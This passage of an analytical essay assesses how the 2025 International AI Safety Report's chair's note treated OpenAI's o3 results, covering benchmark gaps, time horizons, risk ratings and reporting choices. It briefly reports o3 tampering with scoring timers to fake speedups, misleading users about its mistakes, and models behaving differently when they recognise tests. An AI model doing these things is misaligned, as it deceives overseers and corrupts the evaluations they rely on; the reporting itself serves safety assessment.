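Still, 53% was no better than the record Jeremy Berman's hand-built system had held before the o3 announcement. Users of the released model were therefore further from reproducing the result Bengio called a breakthrough than any other o3 result. On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored below 3%.

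### Epoch AI's FrontierMath run

Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath results two days after the release. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that o3 solved about 10% of the problems, while the cheaper o4-mini solved 15 to 19%. Even o3-mini, the small model from January, scored slightly higher than o3.

In Epoch AI's test, a model works on each problem in a single conversation, where it can reason and write and run Python code before submitting one answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says OpenAI's scores may have been higher because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power, or different problems. OpenAI used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch AI used a set of 290 from February 2025.

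The difference in problem sets can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 solved. If the newer set contains all of the older one, a model that solved the same 45 problems and none of the others would still score about 16%. So at least five or six points of the 15-point gap must have another cause.

A different model isn't needed to explain o3's lower scores. OpenAI had announced a score of 32% for o3-mini, but Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. That gap is larger than the one for o3, although anyone could use o3-mini from the day OpenAI announced its score. Differences in how the two organisations ran the test apparently lowered the score by about 20 points.

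Computing power was probably the most important of these differences. The dark part of OpenAI's December bar, which seems to have shown the preview's score with a single attempt, ended at 7 or 8%. The released o3 scored 10% with a single attempt in Epoch AI's test, which is close to that and if anything slightly better. Epoch AI also limited how many tokens a model could use on each problem. In November 2025, it raised the limit tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly running out, so the limit in April must have been about 100,000.

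None of this shows whether OpenAI's access to most of the problems raised the preview's score. But OpenAI had the same access when it developed the released o3, so access is a poor explanation for a gap between the two models' scores.

### The four tests that only OpenAI ran

On SWE-bench Verified, the released o3 scored 2.6 points lower than the preview. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they did not run on its systems, and it did not use a scaffold built specifically for the model. Depending on how many of those 23 tasks o3 would have solved, its score on all 500 would have been between 66% and 70.6%. With this many tasks, chance alone can shift a score by about two points, so the December result held up well, at least in OpenAI's own tests.

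The 4.4-point drop on GPQA Diamond amounts to about nine of the test's 198 questions. It could be partly chance, or a side effect of tuning the model for products.

OpenAI may have scored o3 on AIME by majority vote in December and by single attempts in April. The 83.3% it showed for o1 in December matches o1's earlier majority-vote score. A majority vote always gives a whole number of solved problems, and the o3 preview's 96.7% corresponds to 29 of 30. The released o3's 92% falls between 27 and 28 problems, so it looks like an average over several attempts. If the methods did differ, a drop of one or two problems would not be surprising, even with the same model.

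Whether the Codeforces result held up depends on which rating for the released o3 is right. At 2706, it would be expected to lose to the preview 53% of the time, which is practically a tie, but at 2517 it would be expected to lose 77% of the time. OpenAI used its "most aggressive" level of computing power for the preview's rating, which would easily explain a substantial drop if there was one.

| Test | Likeliest cause of the gap | Other possible causes | Unlikely causes |
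|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Less computing power per puzzle | Different model, no direct training on the puzzles | Different puzzles |
| FrontierMath | Less computing power per problem | Weaker scaffold, different problems (part of the gap) | Training on public problems, since most are unpublished |
| AIME 2024 | Single attempts instead of a majority vote | Different model, chance | Different problems |
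| GPQA Diamond | Different model or chance | Less computing power per question | Different questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | Chance | The 23 missing tasks, different scaffold, different model | None |
| Codeforces | None needed for 2706, less computing power for 2517 | Different model | None |

### How long a task could o3 complete?

Bengio had warned in the note that there was no public information about how o3 would do on more open-ended tasks. METR provided some by testing early versions of the released o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, though it did not test the preview. OpenAI summarises METR's findings in o3's system card, a document about the model's safety.

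To estimate the 50% time horizon, METR has an agent attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity several times each. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's success to how long each task takes people, usually the geometric mean of their successful times. Such a curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. For an agent with a horizon of 90 minutes and a *k* of 1 (chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple), the curve gives 80% for tasks of about 22 minutes and 20% for tasks of six hours.

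METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half and o4-mini's at an hour and a quarter. Both were longer than any other public model's and longer than METR had projected from earlier trends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model from February, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, but METR measured it on an earlier set of tasks, so the comparison with it is only approximate.

In about 1% of attempts, o3 tried to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One task was to speed up an operation on a graphics processor. In 5 of 24 attempts at it, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by making the timer record an implausibly short time. METR counted successful hacks as failures, but a tester who relied only on the automatic score would have overestimated the model.

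The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. It also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every task of that length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

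METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, which are closer to most real work, and scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. So o3 could do more than solve short puzzles, but its 90-minute result was little indication of how it would do on open-ended projects.

### Why the October 2025 figures look lower

The *First Key Update* and an article by three of its authors appeared on the same day in October 2025. Both describe rapid progress, but a reader who compared them with the o3 announcement would think that AI had not improved or had got slightly worse.

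| Test | o3 preview, December 2024 | Starting figure given in October 2025 | Best models, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 40% (late 2024) | over 60% |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% (start of 2025) | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | about 75% (December 2024) | 85% |

The SWE-bench figures are from the *First Key Update*, in which Bengio cites Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. The other two rows are from *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), which gives no source for them.

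Epoch AI runs many of its tests itself, so its results leave out the preview, which OpenAI had not released. For public models, its scores can be lower than the companies' own. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the current method, a simple loop in which a model takes one action at a time, run on 484 of the 500 tasks. In February 2026, Epoch AI substantially changed the scaffold, the environment and the token limits, and scores improved significantly. The "over 60%" of October 2025 came from the older, weaker set-up. The 40% for late 2024 was also conservative, since OpenAI had reported 48.9% for o1 and the best system with a specialised scaffold had reached 55%.

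The article also seems to use the best public model as its starting point, rather than the best announced one. Its figure of about 10% on FrontierMath at the start of 2025 is close to the 11% that Epoch AI measured for o3-mini, and its 75% on GPQA Diamond is close to the 76 to 78% that others had reported for o1.

This was a sensible choice, because tests run in the same way on models that anyone can check measure a trend better than a company's announcement does. But Bengio had used the announced scores in January, and neither October publication explains the change. A sentence on the o3 preview would have prevented the misunderstanding.

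The time-horizon figures are easier to reconcile. Bengio reports a rise from 18 minutes to more than two hours over the past year, while Bengio and colleagues start from about 40 minutes in January 2025. With GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes as the end point, both imply a doubling about every four months.

### When public models caught up

| Test | o3 preview | When a public model or system did better |
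|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | By June 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | Around November 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | Probably late 2025 |
| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | Perhaps April 2025, but only on a later exam |
| Codeforces | 2727 | After April 2025 |
| ARC-AGI | 75.7% and 87.5% | After April 2025 |

Of the tests with a clear date, SWE-bench was the first on which a system matched the o3 preview. A coding system called TRAE had reached 75% by June 2025. Public models matched the preview on FrontierMath in October, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 38% in Epoch AI's test with the larger token limit. The GPQA date is an estimate because leading models still needed just under three points to match the preview, after gaining ten points in ten months.

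AIME 2024 has no clear date because attention moved to the 2025 exam. On AIME 2025, the released o3 scored 98.4% and o4-mini 99.5%, but both could run Python code, and OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools. 42neurons lists o4-mini's Codeforces rating as 2719, eight points below the o3 preview's.

The chart in Bengio's note therefore showed some scores that the public could not get from a model for another five to ten months. It would have misled an official who took it as a picture of what people could do with AI in January 2025, but it was quite a good guide to what was coming that year, and much better than the main text's figures. Bengio was also right about the direction. Progress remained fast, and spending more computing power on each problem became normal.

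His caution about open-ended tasks was justified too. The *First Key Update* reports that the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a realistic customer service simulation, 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, and 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. These results are from 2025, when models had already matched or passed several of the preview's scores.

Code that passes a benchmark's automatic tests may still not be good enough for a software project to accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and would have rejected many of them. The review covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and three of its 12 projects. The tasks were small, and the original human fixes changed only 17 lines of code on average.

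### The benchmarks in 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now close to the benchmark's limit. *SWE-bench Verified* (There's AI For That) lists top scores of 80.9% in November 2025 and 87.6% in April 2026, both reported by the models' developers. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has estimated that 5 to 10% of its tasks contain errors. In an interview with Latent Space, OpenAI's evaluation team discussed unfair tests and models that had seen the tasks in training, and explained its switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

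Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a major update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Both the preview's 25.2% and the released o3's 10% come from the uncorrected version. The errors may have lowered these scores, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. If every error had made a problem impossible to get right, the highest possible score would have been about 58%. The real effect was probably smaller, but nobody can calculate it from the overall scores.

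ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice since 2019, and AI has nearly solved the third version as well. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's own test, using a particularly powerful set-up. OpenAI's figure was 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists and 99.99% in the version it later published. OpenAI also changed the scores it gave for competing models. It lowered the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% on the afternoon of the announcement, and had raised it to 83% by the time Fortune published its article.

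## Did the late results make the report's risk assessments out of date?

The late results mostly did not make the report's risk assessments out of date, at least not immediately. No result that was public on 29 January 2025 contradicted a risk statement in the main text. Within about six months, several of the more specific statements on biological and cyber risk were out of date because of new ratings and tests. The broader statements lasted longer, partly because many only express uncertainty, which is hard to refute.

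The last column of the table stops at February 2026, when Bengio's team reviewed most of these risks again for the second edition.

| Risk | Wrong on 29 January 2025 | Right then, but soon overtaken | Still standing in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks | Nothing known | "Medium" is the highest rating OpenAI has given a model | Nobody knows how much AI helps a novice in practice |
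| Cyber offence | Nothing strictly, but OpenAI probably already had a system it rated above o1 | o1 is "low-risk"; models fail at challenges that take the best teams over 11 minutes | It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more |
| Loss of control | Nothing known | Progress in the relevant capabilities is "modest" | Current AI cannot escape human control |
| Labour market | Nothing known | AI makes programmers much faster | The overall effect on jobs is uncertain |
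| Energy use | Nothing known | No later review in the series | No later review in the series |

### OpenAI's ratings from o1 to o3

Bengio wrote in the chair's note that there was no information to "confirm nor rule out" major new or immediate risks from o3. Some became available within weeks, because OpenAI publishes its own risk ratings for its models.

| Published | System | Biological and similar weapons | Cybersecurity | Autonomy |
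|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1 | Medium | Low | Low |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 25 February 2025 | Deep research, built on an early o3 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 16 April 2025 | Released o3 | Below High | Below High | Below High (AI self-improvement) |

OpenAI's risk scale runs from low through medium and high to critical. Until April 2025, OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if the rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, released two days after the International AI Safety Report, gives the first medium rating for autonomy. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the first medium rating for cybersecurity.

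The last row is not quite comparable with the others. OpenAI had just adopted a new version of its rules, and in its document on the released o3 it reported only that the model did not reach the High threshold in any category.

### Biological risk

The main text's most worrying evidence on biological weapons came from OpenAI's tests of o1. Bengio reports that evaluators preferred o1's plans to PhD experts' plans 72% of the time, and could not find some of the details in o1's plans online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its risk rating from low to medium.

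It did not test whether o1 would help novices. The International AI Safety Report also pointed out in its main text that a novice with a good plan might still be unable to carry it out, since the work takes materials, expertise and manual skill.

o3 did not change the rating. Deep research also got a medium, although the scale is so coarse that two models can share a rating when one is considerably more capable. In April, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* stated that even the company's most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks. So within three months of the note, the company that knew o3 best had ruled out the worst. Outsiders could not check this for the preview.

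On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places it in the same family as o3. OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology, 92 days after finding that o3 fell short of that level, and did the same with GPT-5 in August. The extra tools, a better underlying model and greater caution could each explain the higher rating, and the published ratings don't show how much each contributed.

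Two competitors took similar steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which include stronger security against theft of the model and restrictions aimed at weapons-related misuse. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the model's technical knowledge had reached an early-warning level.

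### What a precautionary safeguard shows

None of the three companies had proved that its model was dangerous. Anthropic could not establish that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show it had. OpenAI described its decision as a precaution taken without definitive evidence.

A simple calculation shows why a company might act on so little. Let *L* be the harm from an attack, *C* the cost of a safeguard that would prevent it, and *p* the chance that the attack would happen without the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having if

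*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If a harm would be 10,000 times as large as the cost of a safeguard that fully prevents it, the safeguard is worth adding at any probability of harm above 0.01%. Real safeguards don't work perfectly, and no company has published a calculation like this. An outsider who sees the safeguard can conclude that the company puts the probability of harm above some low threshold, but not that it thinks the harm is likely.

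The safeguards are still weak evidence that the risk had grown. In January 2025, the highest biological risk rating OpenAI had given a model was medium. By August, three leading developers had decided they could no longer rule out that their models could seriously help would-be attackers. A policymaker who relied on the "medium" rating in the report's main text would by then have been using outdated information.

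Even with full access to their own models, the companies couldn't settle the question for biology, just as Bengio couldn't settle it for o3 in January. So more openness from OpenAI in December would have helped less than one might expect.

### Why a higher score does not mean an equally higher risk

Most harmful projects have several stages, and all of them have to succeed. If the stages are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each stage:

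*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

In a hypothetical project with four stages, someone would succeed at the stages 50%, 10%, 20% and 10% of the time, so their overall chance is 0.1%. If AI makes success at the first stage certain, the overall chance doubles to 0.2%. If AI instead raises one of the 10% stages to 30%, the overall chance triples to 0.3%. A 50-point improvement on a test of the first skill would therefore matter less than a 20-point improvement in one of the two hardest skills.

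Tests of biological knowledge mostly measure skills that a computer can examine through questions and answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report a study in which o3 did better than 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Some of what the study tested was practical knowledge that people usually acquire only by working in a laboratory.

But o3 compared less well with humans when it had to answer in its own words. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares o3 with OpenAI's newer open models on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. On 350 virology questions, every model beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about common laboratory protocols, o3 again did best, but every model scored below the median expert's 42%. The experts were 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

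Even a perfect score on a virology test would leave most stages of a biological attack unmeasured. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), whose own model ranks near the top on one such test, says the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

A better measure would be uplift, which is how much more people achieve with AI than with the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they had few participants, who may not have been typical, and used models that soon became outdated. A more recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a weapon. Researchers have to use stand-ins because testing the real steps could break national security laws or international treaties.

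Scores can also understate risk, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the risk is unchanged. OpenAI calls its test results for deep research a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its testers missed. In hacking tests, a model that almost succeeds gets no credit, though a person working with it could often complete the task.

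### Cyber offence

In the main text, Bengio reports that OpenAI classified o1 as low-risk in cybersecurity. He also cites a study in which models without guidance solved no hacking challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. He notes that newer models, including o1-preview, did better but still struggled with insights that take experts longer.

According to the same paragraph, some models, alone or advising one another, performed about as well as people who were each given around 35 minutes per task. This doesn't conflict with the 11-minute figure, which is how long the fastest experts took.

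The low rating in the International AI Safety Report's main text was correct for o1 but probably too low for OpenAI's best system, deep research, when the report came out on 29 January. OpenAI tested deep research for risks before launching it on 2 February, so it would have needed at least some of the results by 29 January. It had probably already rated the system medium, although it didn't publish that rating until 25 February.

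Deep research's web access complicates the comparison with o1, because many solutions to hacking challenges are available online.

By October 2025, the 11-minute limit almost certainly no longer held. Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems could compete with top human teams in hacking competitions. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61%. In an article published the same month, Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which models had to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software on the first attempt. The best success rate rose from under 10% to almost 30% during 2025.

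Progress was uneven, however. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for secondary-school students but then solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

New evidence also came from real attacks. The main text describes state-sponsored groups using AI for supporting work such as translating technical papers and fixing errors in scripts. According to Bengio and colleagues, one AI developer disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. When the second edition went to press, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out entirely on its own.

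The main text's conclusion that AI could favor either attackers or defenders still held. A defender has to fix every serious flaw because an attacker needs to find only one. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender may notice any of them. If the defender has an independent 10% chance of catching each step, a ten-step attack goes unnoticed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

It is also unclear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Recorded attacks have increased, but better detection would also raise the count, and incident reports rarely show what an attacker could have done without AI.

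### Loss of control

According to the main text, experts agreed that existing AI could not undermine human control. In OpenAI's tests, o1 had shown "rudimentary" versions of some abilities that might one day let AI do so, such as acting autonomously and reasoning about what people believe.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that AI was unlikely to become capable enough for a loss of control in the next several years if progress was slower, but that this could not be ruled out if progress was extremely rapid. The o3 results included no test of control, but they made rapid progress more plausible. A reader who took the note seriously should therefore have become somewhat more worried about the coming years, but not about the models of January 2025.

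Outside tests of the released o3 supported that reading. METR did not think its results pointed to significant catastrophic risk. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that o3 sometimes misled people in experiments, though it scored lower than o1 on tests of "scheming" (pursuing a goal by evading oversight). Apollo thought o3 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way but could cause smaller harms, such as leaving a user with faulty code after misleading them about its own mistake. OpenAI published summaries of both assessments when it released the model.

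METR added that testing a model only after its training is complete gives limited assurance. That caveat became more important over the year. The First Key Update describes laboratory studies in which some models recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently as a result, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence, since the model might act differently in real use.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded, as they had a year earlier, that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. They also found that models had become better at planning and working autonomously, and that dangerous abilities could now more easily go unnoticed before release, which made the evidence for their conclusion less reliable.

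### The labour market

The main text cites an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. It says the effect on work would depend on how fast AI improves, how widely businesses adopt it, and how demand for human labour responds when productivity rises. The o3 results were evidence only about how fast AI improves, since no business could use the model yet.

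Later studies did change the evidence on how much AI helps programmers. The main text reports that they completed an illustrative task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. By October 2025, studies in more realistic settings had produced mixed results. In experiments at large companies, developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks. But in a study of 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well, those using AI took 19% longer.

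In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues repeat the estimates of 60% and 40% and discuss new research from the United States and Denmark that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its total employment. Several other studies found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. That decline began in late 2022, two years before the o3 announcement, so o3 can't have started it.

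### Energy use

According to the main text, data centres and data transmission account for about 1% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions. AI uses 10 to 28% of data centres' energy, which implies that it causes roughly 0.1 to 0.28% of these emissions. Bengio also cites an October 2024 forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centres would account for less than 10% of the growth in electricity demand between 2023 and 2030.

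o3 gave a specific reason to look at such forecasts again. At its high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles, it used 172 times as much computing power as at its low one. What this does to total energy use depends on how often people choose the expensive setting. Suppose that energy use rises in proportion to computing power, and that one request in 100 needs 172 times as much as the others. Average energy use per request would then be 0.99 + 1.72 = 2.71 times as high as if all requests were ordinary. If only one request in 10,000 were that demanding, the average would rise by less than 2%.

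At around $3,400 per puzzle, the second case looked much more realistic in January 2025. Lower prices could change that, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper, and the extra use can offset part of the energy saved through greater efficiency. The main text calls this the rebound effect and gives the example of cars that are driven further because they need less fuel.

OpenAI did not publish o3's energy use with the test results, so outsiders could only make rough estimates like these. The First Key Update has no section on energy, and Bengio's team narrowed the second edition's scope to risks from the most advanced capabilities, which left out environmental effects.

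## Was a signed note a good way to handle late evidence?

A signed note was probably Bengio's best option in January 2025, although he could have improved it by asking other experts to comment and promising a follow-up. The alternatives were to leave o3 out, ask the experts to reopen the text they had agreed on, delay publication until after the Paris summit, or only promise a separate update.

| Option | Speed | Expert agreement | Quality of evidence | Clarity for the reader |
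|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave o3 out | No delay | Unaffected | High, but without the newest result | Poor, since nothing warns readers that AI has advanced |
| Reopen the agreed text | Probably several weeks | Strong, if the panel has time | Company scores mixed in with reviewed research | Good, with one consistent text |
| Delay past the summit | 11 weeks to get outside tests of the released o3 | Strong | Much better by April | Good, but too late for Paris |
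| Add a signed note | Days | One person's view | Company scores and one outside test | Good on the direction, vague on what to reread |
| Promise a separate update | Days for the promise, months for the update | Strong in the update | Better in the update | Poor until the update appears |

No option does well on every criterion, because the project's aims conflict. The UK Government's procedures call for a "shared, science-based, up-to-date understanding" of AI safety, but experts from 30 countries need weeks to agree on a text, so it is slightly out of date by the time they finish.

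### The alternatives

Leaving o3 out would have been normal, since scientific surveys have cutoff dates and the report states its own in the introduction. But OpenAI released o3-mini and deep research shortly before the summit, so delegates would probably have noticed the omission and might have wondered what else was missing.

Reopening the text would have been slow even if the writers had changed only the nine passages that ended up with daggers, because the panel would have had to review the new wording. It also wouldn't have made the evidence any better. OpenAI's own scores would have appeared alongside research that reviewers had checked, and readers might not have noticed the difference. When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the writers would have had to decide again whether to reopen the text.

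A rough calculation shows how often this could happen. Suppose that major results arrive at random, on average once every 99 days, which was the time between o1-preview and o3. The chance of at least one in a period of *t* days is then

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/99).

This gives a 43% chance of such a result during the report's 55-day gap. Even a two-week reopening would have had a 13% chance of another. A rate estimated from one interval is very uncertain, but the timing of o3 was probably not just bad luck. The editors of an annual report with a two-month gap should expect a late result in almost half of its editions, so they need to decide in advance how to handle one.

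A delay of a week or two would have done very little to improve the evidence. The newsletter issue *AISN 47 Reasoning Models* points out that deep research gave the public its first access to the full o3. But only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it, and they were limited to 100 queries. OpenAI also launched it without a system card, so there were no safety results to cite. Outsiders' results for the released o3 appeared in mid-April, nine weeks after the summit.

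Governments had asked for the report before the Paris summit, so a long delay would have defeated its purpose. Missing the summit might have mattered less than it seemed, though Bengio couldn't have known that in January. Knott remarks in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* that the summit's communiqué didn't refer to the report at all.

A promise of a separate update would have been credible, because the UK government (2025) had agreed to keep providing the secretariat and Bengio was staying on as chair for 2025. An update in May could have used the outside tests from April. But delegates in Paris would have learned from a promise alone only that something had happened, so it would have worked better alongside a note than in place of one. Bengio mentions "future publications" in his foreword but gives no subject or date for them.

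### The case for the note

The note was the only option that gave delegates both the agreed survey and a warning about o3 before the summit, and it took up two pages. Contributors did not have to accept it. Readers who distrusted Bengio's judgement could ignore the note and still read the experts' main text unchanged.

Signing the note also avoided a false appearance of agreement. *Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, a chapter on how climate scientists reach agreed positions, describes political philosophers' complaint that consensus assessments can mask legitimate disagreement. Experts did disagree about o3 in January. François Chollet saw a step change in AI's abilities, while Gary Marcus thought nobody could judge the advance without outside scrutiny. A collective statement would have had to describe this dispute, which takes time, or hide it behind vague wording.

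An unnecessary warning would also have done less harm than a missing one. If o3 had been disappointing, officials would have spent a few minutes on the warning, and some researchers would have spent a few weeks studying a model that didn't warrant it. If Bengio had kept quiet and o3 was as good as OpenAI's scores suggested, officials would have started planning with test results from the previous September. He turned out to be right that progress would stay fast, but he deserves credit mainly for judging the risks sensibly with what he knew at the time.

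### The case against it

The best argument against the note is that it put one person's interpretation of a company's claims in the most prominent place in the report. Several groups of reviewers had commented on the main text, whose section on current capabilities starts on page 37. The o3 results appear on page 11, although they had weaker evidence behind them and probably went through less review.

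The note sets an awkward precedent, because it gives companies that want attention from governments a reason to announce results just after the cutoff, when the chair might put them at the front of the report and there would be no time for a full review. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this, since o3 was the last in a series of announcements before Christmas.

Bengio is also not a neutral figure. Knott describes him as vocal on the importance of AI safety. A reader who thought he exaggerated the dangers of AI could have dismissed the note as his personal campaign, and perhaps trusted the rest of the report less because of it.

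These objections have decent replies. Many officials read only the first few pages of a long report, so a warning in an appendix would have missed the people most likely to rely on the key findings. The result Bengio called a breakthrough was the one measured by an outside organisation, ARC Prize. He also said what nobody knew yet, and he took responsibility for the text by presenting it as his own.

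These replies justify putting a note at the front, but not leaving out that OpenAI had run most of the tests itself. Bengio could also have printed a short comment from a more cautious colleague, such as Thomas Dietterich, or offered panel members the same right to a footnote that they had for the main text. With only two pages to read, they might have managed this in a few days. The report doesn't record whether he considered either step.

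There are also ways to involve more people without waiting for full agreement. Three months after the report came out, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested one in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Under their plan, working groups of 15 to 20 experts could write special reports on timely topics. Each report would need approval from two-thirds of its group, which would then publish it immediately as a preliminary draft. The final version would follow after consultation with a senior expert committee.

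For o3, this rule would have required support from 10 to 14 experts. Getting that support seems achievable in 40 days, even with Christmas in between, and it would have answered much of the complaint about a single author. But it would not have improved the evidence, because the experts would have had the same scores from OpenAI.

### What readers took from it

Six summaries from the weeks after publication show how the note came across, and four of them mention o3. These are Jackson's (2025) article for the technology site TechRepublic, *UK's International AI Safety Report Shows Progress is at Breakneck Speed*; Lowey's (2025) article for the Canadian publication Research Money, *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal*; a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin; and Knott's seminar slides. The two that leave o3 out are short notices. The law firm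 Lewis Silkin posted a summary credited to the UK Government on 29 January, and the University of Cape Town's library announced the UK Government publication on 6 February.

| Summary | Attributes the o3 passage to the chair | Keeps the caveat about real-world abilities | Mistake about o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | No | Yes | Says the report assessed o3 |
| Lowey | Yes | No | None |
| Gilbert + Tobin | Yes | No | Says OpenAI had released o3 |
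| Knott | Yes | No | None |

Jackson opens with o3 and credits the breakthrough claim to "a new report published by the U.K. government". Further down, he writes that o3 "was assessed as part of" the report by 96 experts, but Bengio had only described results that others had announced. Jackson also writes that the scores "confirm" that more computing power improves performance, where Bengio had written that it "may help". The words "Chair's note" in the note's title didn't prevent the mistake about the assessment, which is easy to understand because the note is inside the report, ahead of the key findings.

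Yet Jackson is the only one of the four to repeat that nobody knew how well o3 would do on real-world tasks. Lowey and Gilbert + Tobin both quote the note's passage about o3 outperforming many human experts and achieving a breakthrough, but they stop one sentence before this caveat. Bengio had put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end of the paragraph, where a writer short of space could easily drop it. It would have been harder to drop if he had put it in the same sentence as the breakthrough.

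Gilbert + Tobin drew the most dramatic conclusion, writing that o3 "may shift thinking" on whether language models reason or mostly rely on memorised patterns. The firm also understood the report to say that AI would need fundamental breakthroughs after 2030, and wondered whether o3 and DeepSeek's model meant these had come much earlier. Bengio had not suggested any of this, but his general instruction to keep o3 in mind left room for such guesses.

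None of the six summaries argues that the report was stale or that Bengio had overreacted. Gilbert + Tobin comes closest, calling current capabilities a "moving target" and noting that the report doesn't discuss DeepSeek at length. Knott notes that the energy use section predates DeepSeek, but the main complaint in the slides is that the report gives governments too little concrete advice on regulation.

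This is only weak evidence that readers were satisfied. Six summaries are a small sample, and people who summarise a report usually aren't trying to criticise it. The sceptics of December and January had criticised OpenAI and Epoch AI rather than Bengio. Bengio and two of his lead writers made the bluntest published statement that the report couldn't keep up, in the title of their October 2025 article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

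### The sea-level range of 2007

In 2007 the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, handled new evidence in almost the opposite way to Bengio, making it easy to overlook rather than easy to give too much weight. Glaciers in Greenland and ice streams in West Antarctica had recently sped up, and climate models couldn't yet reproduce this. The panel kept the evidence in the agreed text but left it out of the main figures. The table in its summary for policymakers, reproduced by RealClimate (2007), projects a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the text, the IPCC (2007) added that if the extra ice discharge grew in proportion to warming, the upper bound would rise by another 0.1 to 0.2 metres. It also warned that "larger values cannot be excluded" (quoted in GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*). A month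 after the summary came out, RealClimate was correcting misreadings of the range. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that numbers of this kind become anchored in policymakers' minds, while consensus may exclude or downplay more extreme possibilities. A letter to the journal Science, summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused them of making misleading statements about the sea-level range. By 2008, researchers who tried to account for fast ice flow had published estimates of 0.8 to 2 metres by 2100.

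### The Key Updates

In October 2025, Bengio's team introduced Key Updates, short reports on the most important developments between full editions. In the foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio explains that AI is moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes sometimes take only weeks.

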